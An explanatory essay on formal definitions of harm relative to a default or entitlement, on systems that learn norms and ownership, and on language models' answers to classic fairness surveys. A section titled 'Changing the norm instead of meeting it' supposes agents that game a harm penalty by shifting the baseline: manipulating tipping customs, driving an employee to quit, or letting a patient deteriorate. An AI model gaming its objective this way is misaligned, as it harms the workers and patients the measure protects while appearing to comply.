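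The cap seems right if a thief emptied Alice's wallet on the way to dinner, but wrong if she left her money at home to avoid tipping, since the waiter could reasonably say she still owed him $20. To account for this, the model has to include her decision to leave the money at home. If she would have tipped $20 with a full wallet, that decision did $15 worth of harm.

### How the default changes from case to case

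Beckers and colleagues choose different defaults for tipping in different countries. American waiters almost always get a tip and depend on it, so a customer who leaves nothing harms them. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, leaving nothing does the waiter no harm. The two cases have the same causes and can have the same utilities, so only the default, *d*, distinguishes them.

Custom also sets the default in their version of the story about Batman, Robin and the golf clubs. If Robin is Batman's longtime caddy and has received new clubs at the start of every season, Batman harms him by not giving him any this year.

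A default can also be a range. For a child's birthday party where guests usually bring a gift worth $15 to $20, Beckers and colleagues count a cheaper gift as a harm, a more expensive one as a benefit, and one within that range as neither.

In a medical example, the default depends on what the patient is used to. Medication keeps him stable (utility 0.5). Surgery would cure him (utility 1) but has a probability *p* of killing him (utility 0). If the default is full health, medication causes a harm of 0.5 and surgery an expected harm of *p*, so surgery is less harmful whenever *p* is below 0.5. But if the patient has been taking the medication for some time, Beckers and colleagues think 0.5 is a reasonable default. Medication then causes no harm, and surgery has an expected harm of 0.5*p*.

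They see this as an advantage because it captures the idea that we shouldn't gamble when a good enough result is certain. But if the baseline can adapt to bad conditions, a doctor would have to withhold an operation with a 99 percent chance of a complete cure just because the patient had become used to being ill.

### A default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a default *action* instead of a default level of well-being. Suppose an agent takes action *a*, with outcome *y*. If the default action is *ā* and the affected person's utility is *U*, then the harm is

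*h* = Σ *P*(*y*′) · max(0, *U*(*ā*, *y*′) − *U*(*a*, *y*)).

The sum runs over every outcome *y*′ that the default action might have had, and *P*(*y*′) is the probability that it would have had that outcome, given what actually happened. (The full formula also accounts for the circumstances in which the agent acts.) *h* is how much better off the person would have been on average under the default action, counting as zero any case in which they would have been no better off.

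The agent then chooses the action with the highest expected value of

*U* − *λh*,

where *λ* sets how strongly it avoids harm. Richens and colleagues prove that an action's expected utility exceeds that of the default by exactly its expected benefit minus its expected harm. An agent that simply maximizes expected utility will therefore accept any harm in exchange for a slightly larger benefit. With the extra term, each unit of harm counts 1 + *λ* times as much as a unit of benefit, so losses count double when *λ* is 1.

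The tip counts as a harm of 8 if the default action is to leave $20 again, and as a benefit of 12 if the default is to leave nothing.

Richens and colleagues illustrate their definition with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent. Either way, 80 percent survive. If the default is no treatment, Treatment 1 harms nobody, because everyone who dies after taking it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 harms 10 percent of patients, who would have recovered without treatment.

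Beckers and colleagues take being cured as the default and compare each treatment with all the alternatives, which gives harm figures of 16 percent for Treatment 1 and 20 percent for Treatment 2. They object that if the default is to give no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody does no harm and so looks better than one who uses Treatment 2.

This objection applies only if the agent gives harm enough weight, because Richens and colleagues' agent weighs harm against survival. If survival is worth 1 and *λ* is the weight on harm, treating nobody scores 0.5 and Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1*λ*, so the agent withholds the treatment only if *λ* is above 3. Richens and colleagues do use values of 10 and 100 when they apply their method to drug doses, so the objection has some force.

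### Owed by whom?

The default utility belongs to the person who might be harmed, and the default action to the person who might cause the harm. An entitlement usually involves both, because it is something one person owes another.

If the homeowner's default utility is what she would have if her flowers were alive, then the gardener and the passer-by both harmed her by not watering them, since either could have kept her from falling below that default. If we use default actions instead, we can set the gardener's default to watering the flowers and the passer-by's to walking on, so that only the gardener harmed her.

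Richens and colleagues raise the same problem with another story about golf clubs. Alice keeps her clubs instead of giving them to Bob. She does not know that Eve is about to rob Bob, or that Eve would not dare to if he were holding a club. Eve clearly harms Bob, so his default utility must be higher than his utility after the robbery. But that default implies that Alice harmed him too, even though she owed him nothing.

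In another of their examples, a thief takes Bob's money and a kind colleague replaces it. Bob ends up with what he had before, so if that is his default, the theft did not harm him. Richens and colleagues can still count the theft as harmful by considering only the thief's direct effect on Bob and ignoring the colleague's response. But Beckers and colleagues object that the analyst then has another way to adjust the answer, by choosing which effects to consider.

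Default actions work less well as a reference point when a doctor does everything right. Suppose she prescribes the recommended drug and the patient has a rare allergic reaction that is far worse than his illness. If prescribing the drug is her default action, the harm is zero, because the drug is compared with itself. Beckers and colleagues think she clearly harmed him. Richens and colleagues reply that the default need not be what the doctor ought to do, and that here we should compare the drug with no treatment. That gives a sensible answer, but it no longer measures the patient's loss against what the doctor owed him. The recommended drug is a better default for judging whether she wronged him, while no treatment is better for judging whether she set back his interests.

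### When losses count double

We can apply the double weight to the photocopying shop, where a job that used to pay $9 an hour now pays $7. Each worker's baseline is the wage he is owed.

- **The shop cuts its employee's wage**, and he is owed $9. His loss of 2 counts as −4 and the shop's gain as +2, for a total of −2.
- **The employee leaves, and the shop hires a newcomer** at the going rate of $7. The newcomer loses nothing he was owed and the shop gains 2, for a total of +2.

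The shop pays the same wage in both cases, but the scores have opposite signs, which matches how most Canadian respondents judged the two cases.

Now suppose the shop raises a worker's wage from $7 to $9 and later cuts it back to $7, and what he is owed adjusts to each new wage. Counting only the worker, the raise scores +2 and the cut scores −4, for a total of −2. But his wage and what he is owed end up the same as at the start.

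A fixed entitlement avoids this problem. If the worker is owed $7 throughout, the raise scores +2 and the cut −2. If he is owed $9 throughout, the raise removes a shortfall that counted as −4, and the cut restores it. Either way, each wage always has the same score, so the raise and the cut cancel out. When the entitlement moves with the wage, each further raise and cut of this size together lower the total by another 2 points.

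Whether this is incoherent depends on what the score is for. It is wrong as a measure of how well off the worker is, because he earned an extra $2 an hour while the raise lasted, yet he scores lower than a colleague whose wage never changed. It makes more sense as a record of wrongs, because what happened along the way can matter. For example, a thief who returns Ann's bicycle has still stolen it. But a designer who uses the total to rank final outcomes is mistaking a record of wrongs for a measure of how well off people are.

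The confusion could also stop an agent from giving a raise that it expected to have to withdraw later. Employers can avoid this problem by giving a bonus or an explicitly temporary raise, which workers are less likely to see as part of what they are owed.

In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) describe a related problem in medicine, where each new standard treatment becomes the baseline for judging the next. They imagine three options for tuberculosis and rank the possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (cured without side effects).

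| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | One-sixth of patients get 1, five-sixths get 4 |
| Strong antibiotics | Half get 2, half get 5 |
| Weak antibiotics | Five-sixths get 3, one-sixth get 6 |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But at least two-thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than with no treatment. A hospital that switched treatments whenever at least as many patients would gain as lose could therefore end up with one that leaves most patients worse off than no treatment would.

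This happens because the hospital counts how many patients gain or lose but ignores how much. Richens and colleagues' agent can't go around in a circle like this, even if it takes each action it chooses as its new default. It switches only when the gain in expected utility is greater than *λ* times the expected harm, so every switch raises expected utility. Its weakness is that it can be too reluctant to switch. If we use the ranks as utilities, all three options average 3.5, so an agent with any aversion to harm would keep whichever one it started with.

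### Changing the norm instead of meeting it

An agent can eliminate a shortfall by giving people what they are owed or by lowering what they are owed. Suppose a payment app suggests how much customers should tip. While $20 is customary, a $12 tip counts as a harm of 8. The app could reduce this harm to zero by persuading customers to leave $20, or by suggesting $12 to everyone until $12 became the custom. If the app's objective also includes saving customers money, it will choose the second method, which leaves the waiters with no more than before.

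An agent running the shop has a similar incentive to make the employee's job so unpleasant that he quits, because hiring a newcomer scores 4 points more than cutting the employee's wage. A designer could discourage this by counting the employee's treatment and the loss of his job as harms too.

Richens and colleagues also outline a version for agents that make a series of decisions, such as a system that adjusts a patient's treatment over time. At each step, this version compares the immediate result with what the standard treatment would have achieved given the patient's *current* condition. If an earlier decision lets the patient deteriorate until the standard treatment can do little, later decisions will have a lower baseline. The agent still loses reward if the patient does badly, but the extra penalty for harm no longer applies to all of the patient's loss.

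One remedy is to keep using the initial norm. The $12 tip would then count as a harm of 8 whatever the app persuaded people to accept. But this would also ignore legitimate changes in what people are owed. If Ann sold her bicycle to Ben, it would still count as hers.

Another approach is to measure harm against the norm that would have existed without the agent's influence, much as some impact measures compare the world with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing. Richens and colleagues describe a method by Farquhar, Carey and Everitt that could be adapted for this. The method doesn't count any benefit that comes from changing a user's preferences, which discourages the agent from manipulating them. A designer could similarly ignore any benefit that comes from changing a norm.

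The app would then have no incentive to undermine the custom, though customs could still change for other reasons. But the method would also ignore a new wage that the agent had negotiated fairly. To allow for such cases, the designer could accept changes that the affected people had validly consented to.

### Does the default assume the answer?

If an analyst can choose the default *d* after deciding whether someone was harmed, the formula adds nothing to that decision. An example from Beckers and colleagues shows how easily this can happen. A hospital could save five patients by killing Billy, a healthy passer-by, and transplanting his organs. Beckers and colleagues take the default to be that Billy and the patients "continue in their current state of health", and conclude that killing Billy harms him and that leaving him alone harms nobody.

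But the patients will die without the transplants. If their default is to stay alive in their present condition, then leaving Billy alone harms all five by the definition, because it makes them worse off than their default when an alternative would have saved them. The conclusion follows only if the patients' default is death from their illnesses. That is a reasonable choice, because nobody owes them Billy's organs, but it builds the moral judgment into the default.

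Both groups accept that the default comes from outside their definitions. Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage because it shows what people disagree about. For example, people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a suffering patient by euthanizing him may be using different defaults. They offer no general method for choosing a default, but they say that anyone who claims there was harm must justify both the default and the utilities.

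Richens and colleagues think that claims about harm are ambiguous in the same way as claims that a drug is effective, which depend on what the drug is compared with. They call the ability to choose the comparison "a feature rather than a fault". They compare the outcome with giving the treatment when a doctor fails to give one that guidelines require, and with doing nothing when a bystander with no duty of care does not act.

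These replies are convincing as a defense of the mathematics. A formula can be useful without supplying its own inputs, and stating the default openly makes it harder to change from one case to the next. But anyone applying these definitions should choose the default before judging a case, just as researchers usually choose the comparison in a drug trial before they see the results. A law that forbids an AI system to cause harm would also have to specify the default, because neither definition can determine it.

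Later work has mostly chosen defaults that do not depend on entitlements. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) adopts the default-utility definition for safety requirements, with the expected or "normal" utility as the default. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) compares the prediction an expert makes with a system's help to the one the expert would have made alone. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares pairs of actions, and counts an individual as harmed if the action that is better on average is worse for that person. These comparisons are easier to specify than what someone is owed, but they can't distinguish Ben's theft of a bicycle from his taking back his own.

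There is also little evidence that people judge harm as the default-utility formula describes. Beckers and colleagues cite experiments by Rigoli and colleagues in which people chose differently between the same monetary gambles depending on whether the context was low-value or high-value. A default that shifts with the context would explain this, but Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that a change in the utilities would explain it equally well. In a more direct test, researchers would ask one group how much the waiter is owed and another how badly a $12 tip harms him, then check whether the first group's answers predict the second's.

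## Learning what people are owed from examples and behaviour

Both definitions of harm need someone to supply the default. A designer could specify what a waiter or a borrower is owed, but nobody can list every entitlement in advance, so researchers have tried to build systems that learn what people are owed. A system might learn from people's corrections, from their behaviour, or from large collections of written judgments.

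### A robot that people can correct

Suppose a cleaning robot reaches for a mug and someone calls out, "Don't, that's Casey's!" As Tan and colleagues point out, the speaker is telling the robot who owns the mug, that it shouldn't pick the mug up, and that the ownership is the reason. They designed their 2018 system to use all three.

The robot keeps its ownership probabilities in a graph that links objects to people. The probabilities for one object can add up to more than 1, because people can own things jointly. The robot also keeps a list of permissions for particular objects. A typical rule is "forbid throwing away if owned by anyone". If the robot is 75 percent sure that Alexis owns a wallet, the rule applies to the wallet with a probability of 0.75. The robot won't throw the wallet away if that probability is above a threshold set by the user.

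To learn a rule from examples, the robot starts with a rule that forbids an action on every object. It then adds conditions, such as "if it is red" or "if someone owns it", and looks for the version that wrongly forbids the fewest permitted cases. If someone later permits something the rules forbid, the robot adds an exception that covers as few of the known forbidden cases as possible. People can also state a rule directly. The robot may narrow it to fit earlier permissions, since someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may only mean "while I'm using it".

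A reprimand can also tell the robot who owns something. The robot uses Bayes' rule:

P(Casey owns it | forbidden) = P(forbidden | Casey owns it) × P(Casey owns it) / P(forbidden).

Suppose the robot gives the mug a 30 percent chance of being Casey's and, independently, a 20 percent chance of being Blake's. Its only rule is not to throw away things that people own. The chance that the rule protects the mug is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. If someone stops the robot from throwing the mug away, the chance that Casey owns it rises to 0.3/0.44, or 68 percent, and the chance that Blake does rises to 45 percent. But if the mug was red and another rule already forbade throwing away red things, the chances would stay at 30 and 20 percent, because that rule would explain why the robot was stopped whether or not anyone owned the mug.

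The robot may also be wrong about the rule rather than the owner. Tan and colleagues use a rough threshold to decide which to revise. If more than 10 percent of the permissions people have given conflict with the robot's rules, it searches for new rules. Otherwise, it revises its estimate of who owns the object.

The researchers tested the system in a simulation with 20 colored blocks. Three people owned five blocks each, and nobody owned the other five. The robot had to learn not to throw away anything that someone owned, not to pick up one particular person's blocks, and not to collect red ones. The table shows how often the robot's rules correctly classified an action as allowed or forbidden.

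| What the robot knew about owners | Told the permissions for every block | Told them for half | Told them for a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owned each block | 99.5% | 94.5% | 78.7% |
| Owners with 40 to 80 percent certainty | 88.9% | 84.2% | 76.1% |

A robot that assumed it could do anything would have been right 58.3 percent of the time. A robot that learned from people's corrections as it tried to throw everything away made about 6 mistakes, compared with 15 for one that learned nothing.

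In another test, the robot learned who owned half the blocks and predicted the owners of the rest with about 90 percent accuracy. It based its predictions on each block's position and color and on who had recently handled it. The test was fairly easy because the simulation put each person's blocks close together. Adding inferences from the rules did not improve the predictions, since the robot was already being told the owners along with the permissions. Tan and colleagues say that the robot also infers owners correctly from permissions alone, but they give no figures.

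Their video demonstration shows a more serious weakness. The robot refuses to throw away an object that it thinks belongs to one user, but throws it away after a second user claims to be the sole owner, so a thief could get the same result by lying. The system also can't represent borrowing, a gap that *Whose Is This?* addressed in 2026.

### Watching what people leave alone

A robot that learns from reprimands has to make mistakes first. It might avoid some of them by watching what people choose not to do. Oldenburg and Tan (2024) developed a method for this in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*. Each simulated agent assumes that the others know a shared set of norms and mostly obey them while pursuing their own interests. If the others keep passing up something they would like to have, a shared prohibition is a plausible explanation.

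Suppose Ben is picking apples near the border between his land and Ann's. The nearest apple is on Ann's land and is worth 2 to him. The nearest one on his own land is farther away and is worth 1. If there is a norm against taking apples from other people's land, breaking it costs him 3, so Ann's apple is worth −1. The method assumes that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. The probability that Ben takes his own apple is then

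- *e*¹/(*e*¹ + *e*²) = 0.27 if there is no norm;
- *e*¹/(*e*¹ + *e*⁻¹) = 0.88 if there is one.

Each time Ben passes up Ann's apple, the odds that the norm exists rise by a factor of 0.88/0.27, or about 3.3. An observer who starts with a 5 percent probability that the norm exists reaches 15 percent after one such choice, 65 percent after three and 95 percent after five. If Ben then takes one of Ann's apples, the probability falls to 76 percent.

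If the nearest apple had been on Ben's own land, with the values of 2 and 1 swapped, reaching 95 percent would have taken 20 observations, because Ben would have had little reason to take Ann's apple anyway.

Oldenburg and Tan tested the method in a simulated world where agents eat apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Three experienced agents followed five norms, while a newcomer watched them and considered 68 possible norms. The newcomer accepted a norm when it was at least 95 percent sure the norm was real. After 300 steps, it had accepted 83 percent of the real norms, on average. But only 32 percent of the norms it had accepted were real, or roughly four right and nine wrong. When the experienced agents followed only one norm, 6 percent of the norms the newcomer accepted were real.

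Some of these errors were minor, because the newcomer often accepted several overlapping versions of the same rule. Others were more worrying. For example, it concluded that agents must not move when the river was more than 55 percent dirty. They had never done so, but only because they cleaned the river regularly and it never got that dirty.

The newcomer also missed a real obligation. Farmers were supposed to pay cleaners in apples, but had to chase them around to do so. After 300 steps, the newcomer was only about 40 percent sure that this norm existed. Oldenburg and Tan explain that when an obligation was hard to meet, the newcomer often treated it as if it didn't exist. A system with this flaw might conclude that workers are owed nothing if their employer often fails to pay them.

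In a further experiment, older agents died and inexperienced ones replaced them. The group could pass on a prohibition even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but it tended to forget obligations even when agents lived for 600. This was partly because agents regularly changed which norms they were following and abandoned half-finished tasks. Newcomers also had fewer chances to see an obligation being met, since it applied only to agents in a particular role at certain times.

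### Collecting people's judgments

Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by asking people what they think is acceptable. In the first of three large projects, *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) gathered 104,000 one-line situations from two Reddit forums, an advice column and a collection of short stories. Crowd workers wrote 292,000 "rules of thumb" about them, as if explaining good behavior to a five-year-old. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", workers wrote, among other rules, that it is unacceptable to injure a person and that people should not steal.

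Workers also labeled whether the action in each rule was legal, how much cultural pressure they felt about it, and how many people would probably agree with the judgment. Forbes and colleagues treat legality as a prescriptive norm and cultural pressure as a descriptive one. But cultural pressure mostly reflects what other people think someone should do, and no label records how often people do it. The labels also show who should follow a rule, but not to whom that person owes it.

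The language models of the time learned these distinctions unevenly. When the researchers asked GPT-2 XL for an action with a particular level of cultural pressure, it scored 0.42 out of 1, compared with 0.21 for choosing at random. For legality, it scored 0.74, the same as choosing at random. *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022) reports that many situations in the data have only a few rules, and that most of these situations have rules supporting only one side of the moral judgment.

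Judgments about an action often depend on who is doing it, so for *NormBank*, Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) asked American crowd workers to describe when a behavior would be expected, okay or unexpected. For example, people expect a customer in a café to drink coffee, but not a barista who is working. The collection contains 155,000 such norms. The best of three trained classifiers chose the right label 75.4 percent of the time. Human disagreement may explain some of the errors, since other people judged only 55 percent of the workers' entries to be correct.

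A more basic problem with using NormBank as a source of entitlements is that its label "expected" covers anything "required by duty or anticipated with high probability". If borrowers should return Ann's bicycle on Sunday but usually return it on Wednesday, both days count as expected. This is reasonable for Ziems and colleagues' purpose, which was to describe regularities in behavior rather than say what people ought to do. But a system trained only on these labels could not determine whether a Wednesday return gives Ann less than she is owed.

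The best-known project is Delphi, a language model described in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) and trained on 1.7 million judgments, most of them from Social Chemistry 101. Delphi rates killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. On examples it had not seen, it matched crowd workers' judgments 92.8 percent of the time, compared with 60.2 percent for GPT-3. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), also reports 79.5 percent for GPT-4, a general model from 2023.

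These comparisons favour Delphi because the test examples came from the same collection as its training data. Part of its lead may come from having learned the labelling conventions used in that collection. GPT-3's score rose to 82.8 percent when its instructions included a few examples. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue that such a model can at best imitate the people who supplied the data, as they were when they supplied it.

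Delphi's failures became public quickly because anyone could question it online. It called spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children okay but $15 billion wasteful, according to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*. Visitors also got it to produce racist and sexist judgments, and the website added a disclaimer within days. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that Delphi had trouble judging unlawful acts, such as running a red light when in a hurry. In the journal version, Jiang and colleagues list pervasive biases and cultural insensitivity among its failures and recommend combining crowd judgments with explicit principles of justice.

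Even an accurate Delphi would be a poor guide to what people are owed. Talat and colleagues point out that its answers mix morality with medical advice, religious rules and politics. Its answer to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "It's bad", though doing so violates nobody's entitlement. Talat and colleagues also object that a system that issues moral judgments can't be purely descriptive, because such judgments are claims about how things ought to be. The objection is especially strong if a designer uses Delphi's predictions to set the default in a definition of harm, since the crowd workers' opinions then become the standard for everyone the system affects.

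### When two rules fit the same behavior

A system that learns from behavior can also be wrong about what people are owed even if it predicts their actions perfectly. Suppose Ann and Ben share a refrigerator, and a household robot observes the following.

| Food | Who bought it | Where it is | Who eats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yogurt | Ann | Ann's shelf | Ann |
| Ham | Ben | Ben's shelf | Ben |
| Cheese | Ann | Ann's shelf | Ann |
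| Soup | Ben | Ben's shelf | Ben |

One rule that fits these observations is that food belongs to the person who bought it. Another is that food belongs to the person whose shelf it is on. Ann and Ben may also have no rule and eat from their own shelves out of habit. All three explanations predict every row equally well, so the observations don't favor any of them. More rows of the same kind wouldn't solve this identification problem.

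The difference between the explanations matters in practice only when they lead to different conclusions. One day Ann's shelf is full, so she puts her new cheese on Ben's, and Ben asks the robot to make him a sandwich. Using the cheese takes something from Ann under the first rule, but not under the second.

The robot could learn more from how people react when something unusual happens.

| | The buyer owns the cheese | The shelf's user owns the cheese | Habit only |
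|---|---|---|---|
| Ben eats it | Ann protests, and Ben apologizes or buys her more | Nobody protests | Nobody protests |
| Ann wants it back | She takes it | She asks Ben's permission | She takes it |

Suppose the robot initially thinks the two ownership rules are equally likely, and that Ann has a 60 percent chance of protesting if buyers own their food but only a 10 percent chance if the shelf determines ownership. If she protests, and we ignore the possibility of habit, the robot should become 86 percent sure that buyers own their food. It therefore learns more about the rules from one protest than from any number of ordinary meals.

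None of these reactions is conclusive. Ann might protest because she is hungry, and Ben might apologize to be polite or buy more cheese to keep the peace. Ann might also ask permission out of courtesy. A protest from a roommate who doesn't eat cheese would be better evidence, like the children's protests on other people's behalf.

### Fear, custom and rights that nobody tests

People can also comply with a demand without thinking they owe anything. Suppose every shopkeeper on a street pays a gang $100 a week. They all act against their financial interests, which Oldenburg and Tan's method treats as a sign of a norm. If a designer used the usual payment as the gang's default utility, a shopkeeper who stopped paying would count as harming the gang.

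Watching for punishment would not solve this. Oldenburg and Tan, who left punishment out of their experiments, note that it can show that a norm exists and give people a reason to obey it. But the gang punishes shopkeepers who don't pay, just as a landlord evicts tenants who don't pay. The neighbors' opinions would be more useful, because they would probably be glad for a shopkeeper who escaped the gang but might disapprove of a tenant who cheated a fair landlord.

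If Ann makes Ben coffee every morning as a kindness, he can expect it without being owed it. But he might come to feel entitled to it, as customers can come to feel entitled to a customary price. A robot can't learn from the number of cups whether Ben feels entitled to the coffee or only expects it. It would learn more from whether Ann apologizes when she skips a morning, and whether Ben thinks she should.

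The opposite problem arises when a right is so secure that nobody violates it. If nobody in the house ever reads anyone else's diary, nobody protests or apologizes, and a robot that learns from reactions has no examples. Collections of judgments may miss such rights too, because people seldom ask an internet forum about something nobody disputes. It would be better in these cases to tell the robot the rule, as Tan and colleagues' system allows.

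Researchers who collect judgments could also ask, for each situation, who would have a right to complain, whether anyone owes an apology, what would make up for the loss, and whose permission would have made the action acceptable. Social Chemistry 101, NormBank and Delphi's training data do not cover these questions systematically. The answers would distinguish drinking soy milk despite being allergic to it, where nobody else has a right to complain, from returning Ann's bicycle three days late, where Ann does.

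## Language models and the classic fairness questions

General-purpose language models learn from far more text than any collection of labelled judgments contains. That text includes complaints about prices and pay and much of the published research on fairness, so the models may pick up customary entitlements that nobody has labelled for them. Economists have tested for this by giving models the questions that researchers once asked people, such as whether it is fair for a hardware store to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm.

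### The snow shovels again

In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton (2023) asked GPT-3, then one of OpenAI's most capable models, the shovel question. He varied the new price ($16, $20, $40 or $100) and whether the question said the store "raises" or "changes" it. He also told the model to answer as someone with particular politics, from socialist to libertarian.

GPT-3 rated $16 and $20 as acceptable with a moderate or libertarian persona, but rated all four prices as unfair with a conservative one. It did not rate $40 as acceptable with any persona. The wording changed the rating only for the socialist persona at $20, from unfair to very unfair when the prompt used "raises".

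Horton suggested that inflation might explain some of the tolerance for a $20 shovel, since the top shovel listed on Amazon in December 2022 cost about $38. If people use the going rate as their reference price, $20 is cheap even after the storm.

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4 in a revised paper under the same title. They collected 100 answers for each combination of six personas and the same four prices, or 2,400 in all. The table gives each persona's average rating across the four prices, on a scale from 1 (very unfair) to 4 (completely fair), calculated from the paper's regression results.

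| Persona | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Socialist | 1.25 |
| Leftist | 1.30 |
| Liberal | 1.95 |
| Moderate | 2.69 |
| Conservative | 2.99 |
| Libertarian | 3.55 |

The left-leaning personas always rated the original rise to $20 as unfair or very unfair, as 82 percent of the Canadian respondents had. Higher prices received lower ratings, but the persona's politics made much more difference. Raising the price from $16 to $100 lowered the rating by about half a point, while changing the persona from libertarian to socialist lowered it by 2.3 points. Price alone accounted for 4 percent of the variation in the answers, and politics alone for 80 percent.

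The personas' judgments differed between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The conservative persona rejected every price with GPT-3, but its average rating with GPT-4 was almost exactly "acceptable". The libertarian persona rejected $40 with GPT-3, but its average rating with GPT-4, across prices up to $100, was between "acceptable" and "completely fair". At least one of the models must therefore be a poor guide to how real conservatives and libertarians judge shovel prices.

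GPT-4 is also well out of date, because companies have replaced their leading models several times since 2023. Horton and his coauthors ran a hiring experiment on 43 models in the same paper, but they report the shovel results only for GPT-4.

### What a single price rise cannot show

GPT-4's answers resemble ordinary disapproval of steep price rises. They don't show whether the model distinguishes what customers are owed from what they would like. A model that rated any price increase low would give much the same answers as one that applied dual entitlement, because in the shovel question the store raises its price when its costs have not risen.

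The 1986 survey included other questions on which these two possibilities come apart.

| Question | If the model objects to any higher price or lower pay | If the model follows dual entitlement |
|---|---|---|
| A store raises the price of shovels by $5 after a storm | Unfair | Unfair |
| A grocer pays 30 cents more for lettuce and charges 30 cents more | Unfair | Acceptable |
| A company cuts wages by 10 percent, or stops a 10 percent bonus | Both unfair | Only the wage cut is unfair |
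| A shop cuts an employee's wage from $9 to $7, or hires a replacement at $7 | Both unfair | Only the wage cut is unfair |

The right-hand column matches what most of the Canadians said. No published study appears to have tested a recent model on these contrasting questions, although they would cost very little to run. Horton and colleagues' rewordings changed the item for sale, the place or the event, so they did not test these contrasts.

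Such a test would not require a model to use the rating scale exactly as people do. Similarly, most of Arbel's experiments on legal judgments test only whether a model's ratings move in the same direction as people's when one fact changes. They leave open whether a model's 4 means the same as a person's 4. Direction is also what matters for dual entitlement, because ratings should improve when the grocer's costs go up, whatever the starting rating.

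*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), a survey experiment, describes full-time workers in Germany, such as a 25-year-old software developer from Turkey with no experience who earns €4,800 a month, and asks whether the income is unjustly low, just or unjustly high. The answers can show what kinds of people a model rates as deserving more. But the question mentions no earlier wage, so it can't test whether a worker's history with an employer creates an entitlement, as it did for the employee in the photocopying shop.

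### Does a bigger rise count as more unfair?

GPT-4's ratings fell as the shovel price rose. By contrast, when Kahneman and colleagues asked about a grocery chain that charged more where it had no competition, people's answers did not differ significantly between mark-ups of 5, 10 and 15 percent. Because these are different scenarios, the results don't establish that only the model is sensitive to how much more a seller charges.

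The two results are compatible, however, because the shovel prices cover a much wider range, with rises of about 7, 33, 167 and 567 percent. On a $15 shovel, the difference between a 5 percent rise and a 15 percent rise is $1.50. GPT-4's average rating fell by about 0.006 points per dollar, so an extra $1.50 would lower it by only 0.009 points, too little for any ordinary survey to detect. People might also have objected more strongly if the grocery chain had charged six times as much.

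The scenarios also differ in that the chain's prices are permanently higher in one community, while the hardware store's price jumps overnight during an emergency. But the comparison is fair in one respect, since each respondent and each run of GPT-4 saw only one price.

A constant effect per dollar may also be the wrong way to describe a model's responses. GPT-3's moderate persona accepted a price of $20 and rejected $40, which looks more like a threshold. But under dual entitlement, even a $1 rise is unfair if the store's costs have not changed, so the threshold would be zero. The moderate persona's answers fit some other standard, such as the current market price of a shovel or a limit on how much a shop may reasonably add.

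Models can also be less sensitive than people to the size of an unfairness. In a game described in *Outraged AI* (2025), players could pay to punish someone for dividing money unfairly. People punished more often as the division became more unequal. The punishment rates of GPT-3.5, o3-mini and two DeepSeek models jumped when the split changed from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed high through 20–10. The threshold may be so sharp because an equal split is an obvious reference point, whereas in the shovel question a model has to infer one. The tasks and models differ too much to be sure.

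Choices in such games are also hard to interpret as judgments about what people are owed. Araujo and Uhlig (2026) found in *How does AI Distribute the pie?* that models sometimes offered the other player a large share in the ultimatum game, where that player can refuse and leave both with nothing. The models' stated reason for these offers was the risk of refusal.

### Inflation and other reference points

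Researchers have tested more recent models for money illusion, the habit of thinking in dollars that apparently led most Canadians to accept a raise smaller than inflation. In *Money Illusion in Large Language Models*, Ciganovic, Macchitella and Panaccione (2025) gave six models a set of questions that Shafir, Diamond and Tversky published in 1997. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers put every question to each model ten times, for a total of 60 answers per question.

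In one question, two graduates start on the same salary. The first gets a 2 percent raise in a year without inflation, and the second gets a 5 percent raise in a year with 4 percent inflation, so the first gains more purchasing power. Another question is what it costs to drink a bottle of wine that you bought for $20 and could now sell for $75.

The question closest to the 1986 wage questions describes two publishing firms. In a year without inflation, one firm gives half its editors a 6 percent raise and the other half 1 percent. The other firm gives raises of 15 and 10 percent, but inflation is 9 percent, so its raises are worth roughly the same as the first firm's.

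| Answer | Models | People in 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| The graduate with the 2 percent raise is doing better economically | 98% | 71% |
| The graduate with the 2 percent raise is happier | 47% | 36% |
| The firm with the 6 and 1 percent raises has more morale problems | 60% | 49% |
| Drinking the wine costs $75 | 97% | 20% |

Ciganovic and colleagues conclude that the models mostly avoided money illusion when a question called for an objective evaluation, and resembled people more when it concerned feelings or fairness. On morale, the models' answers showed more money illusion than people's, by 11 points. But the researchers pooled the models' answers, so one or two models could account for the difference.

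The happiness and morale questions also call for predictions about other people. A model could correctly predict that workers will resent a raise that is small in dollars without using dollars as the baseline when it judges whether they have received what they are owed. In the 1986 question about pay and inflation, respondents judged directly whether the employer had acted fairly.

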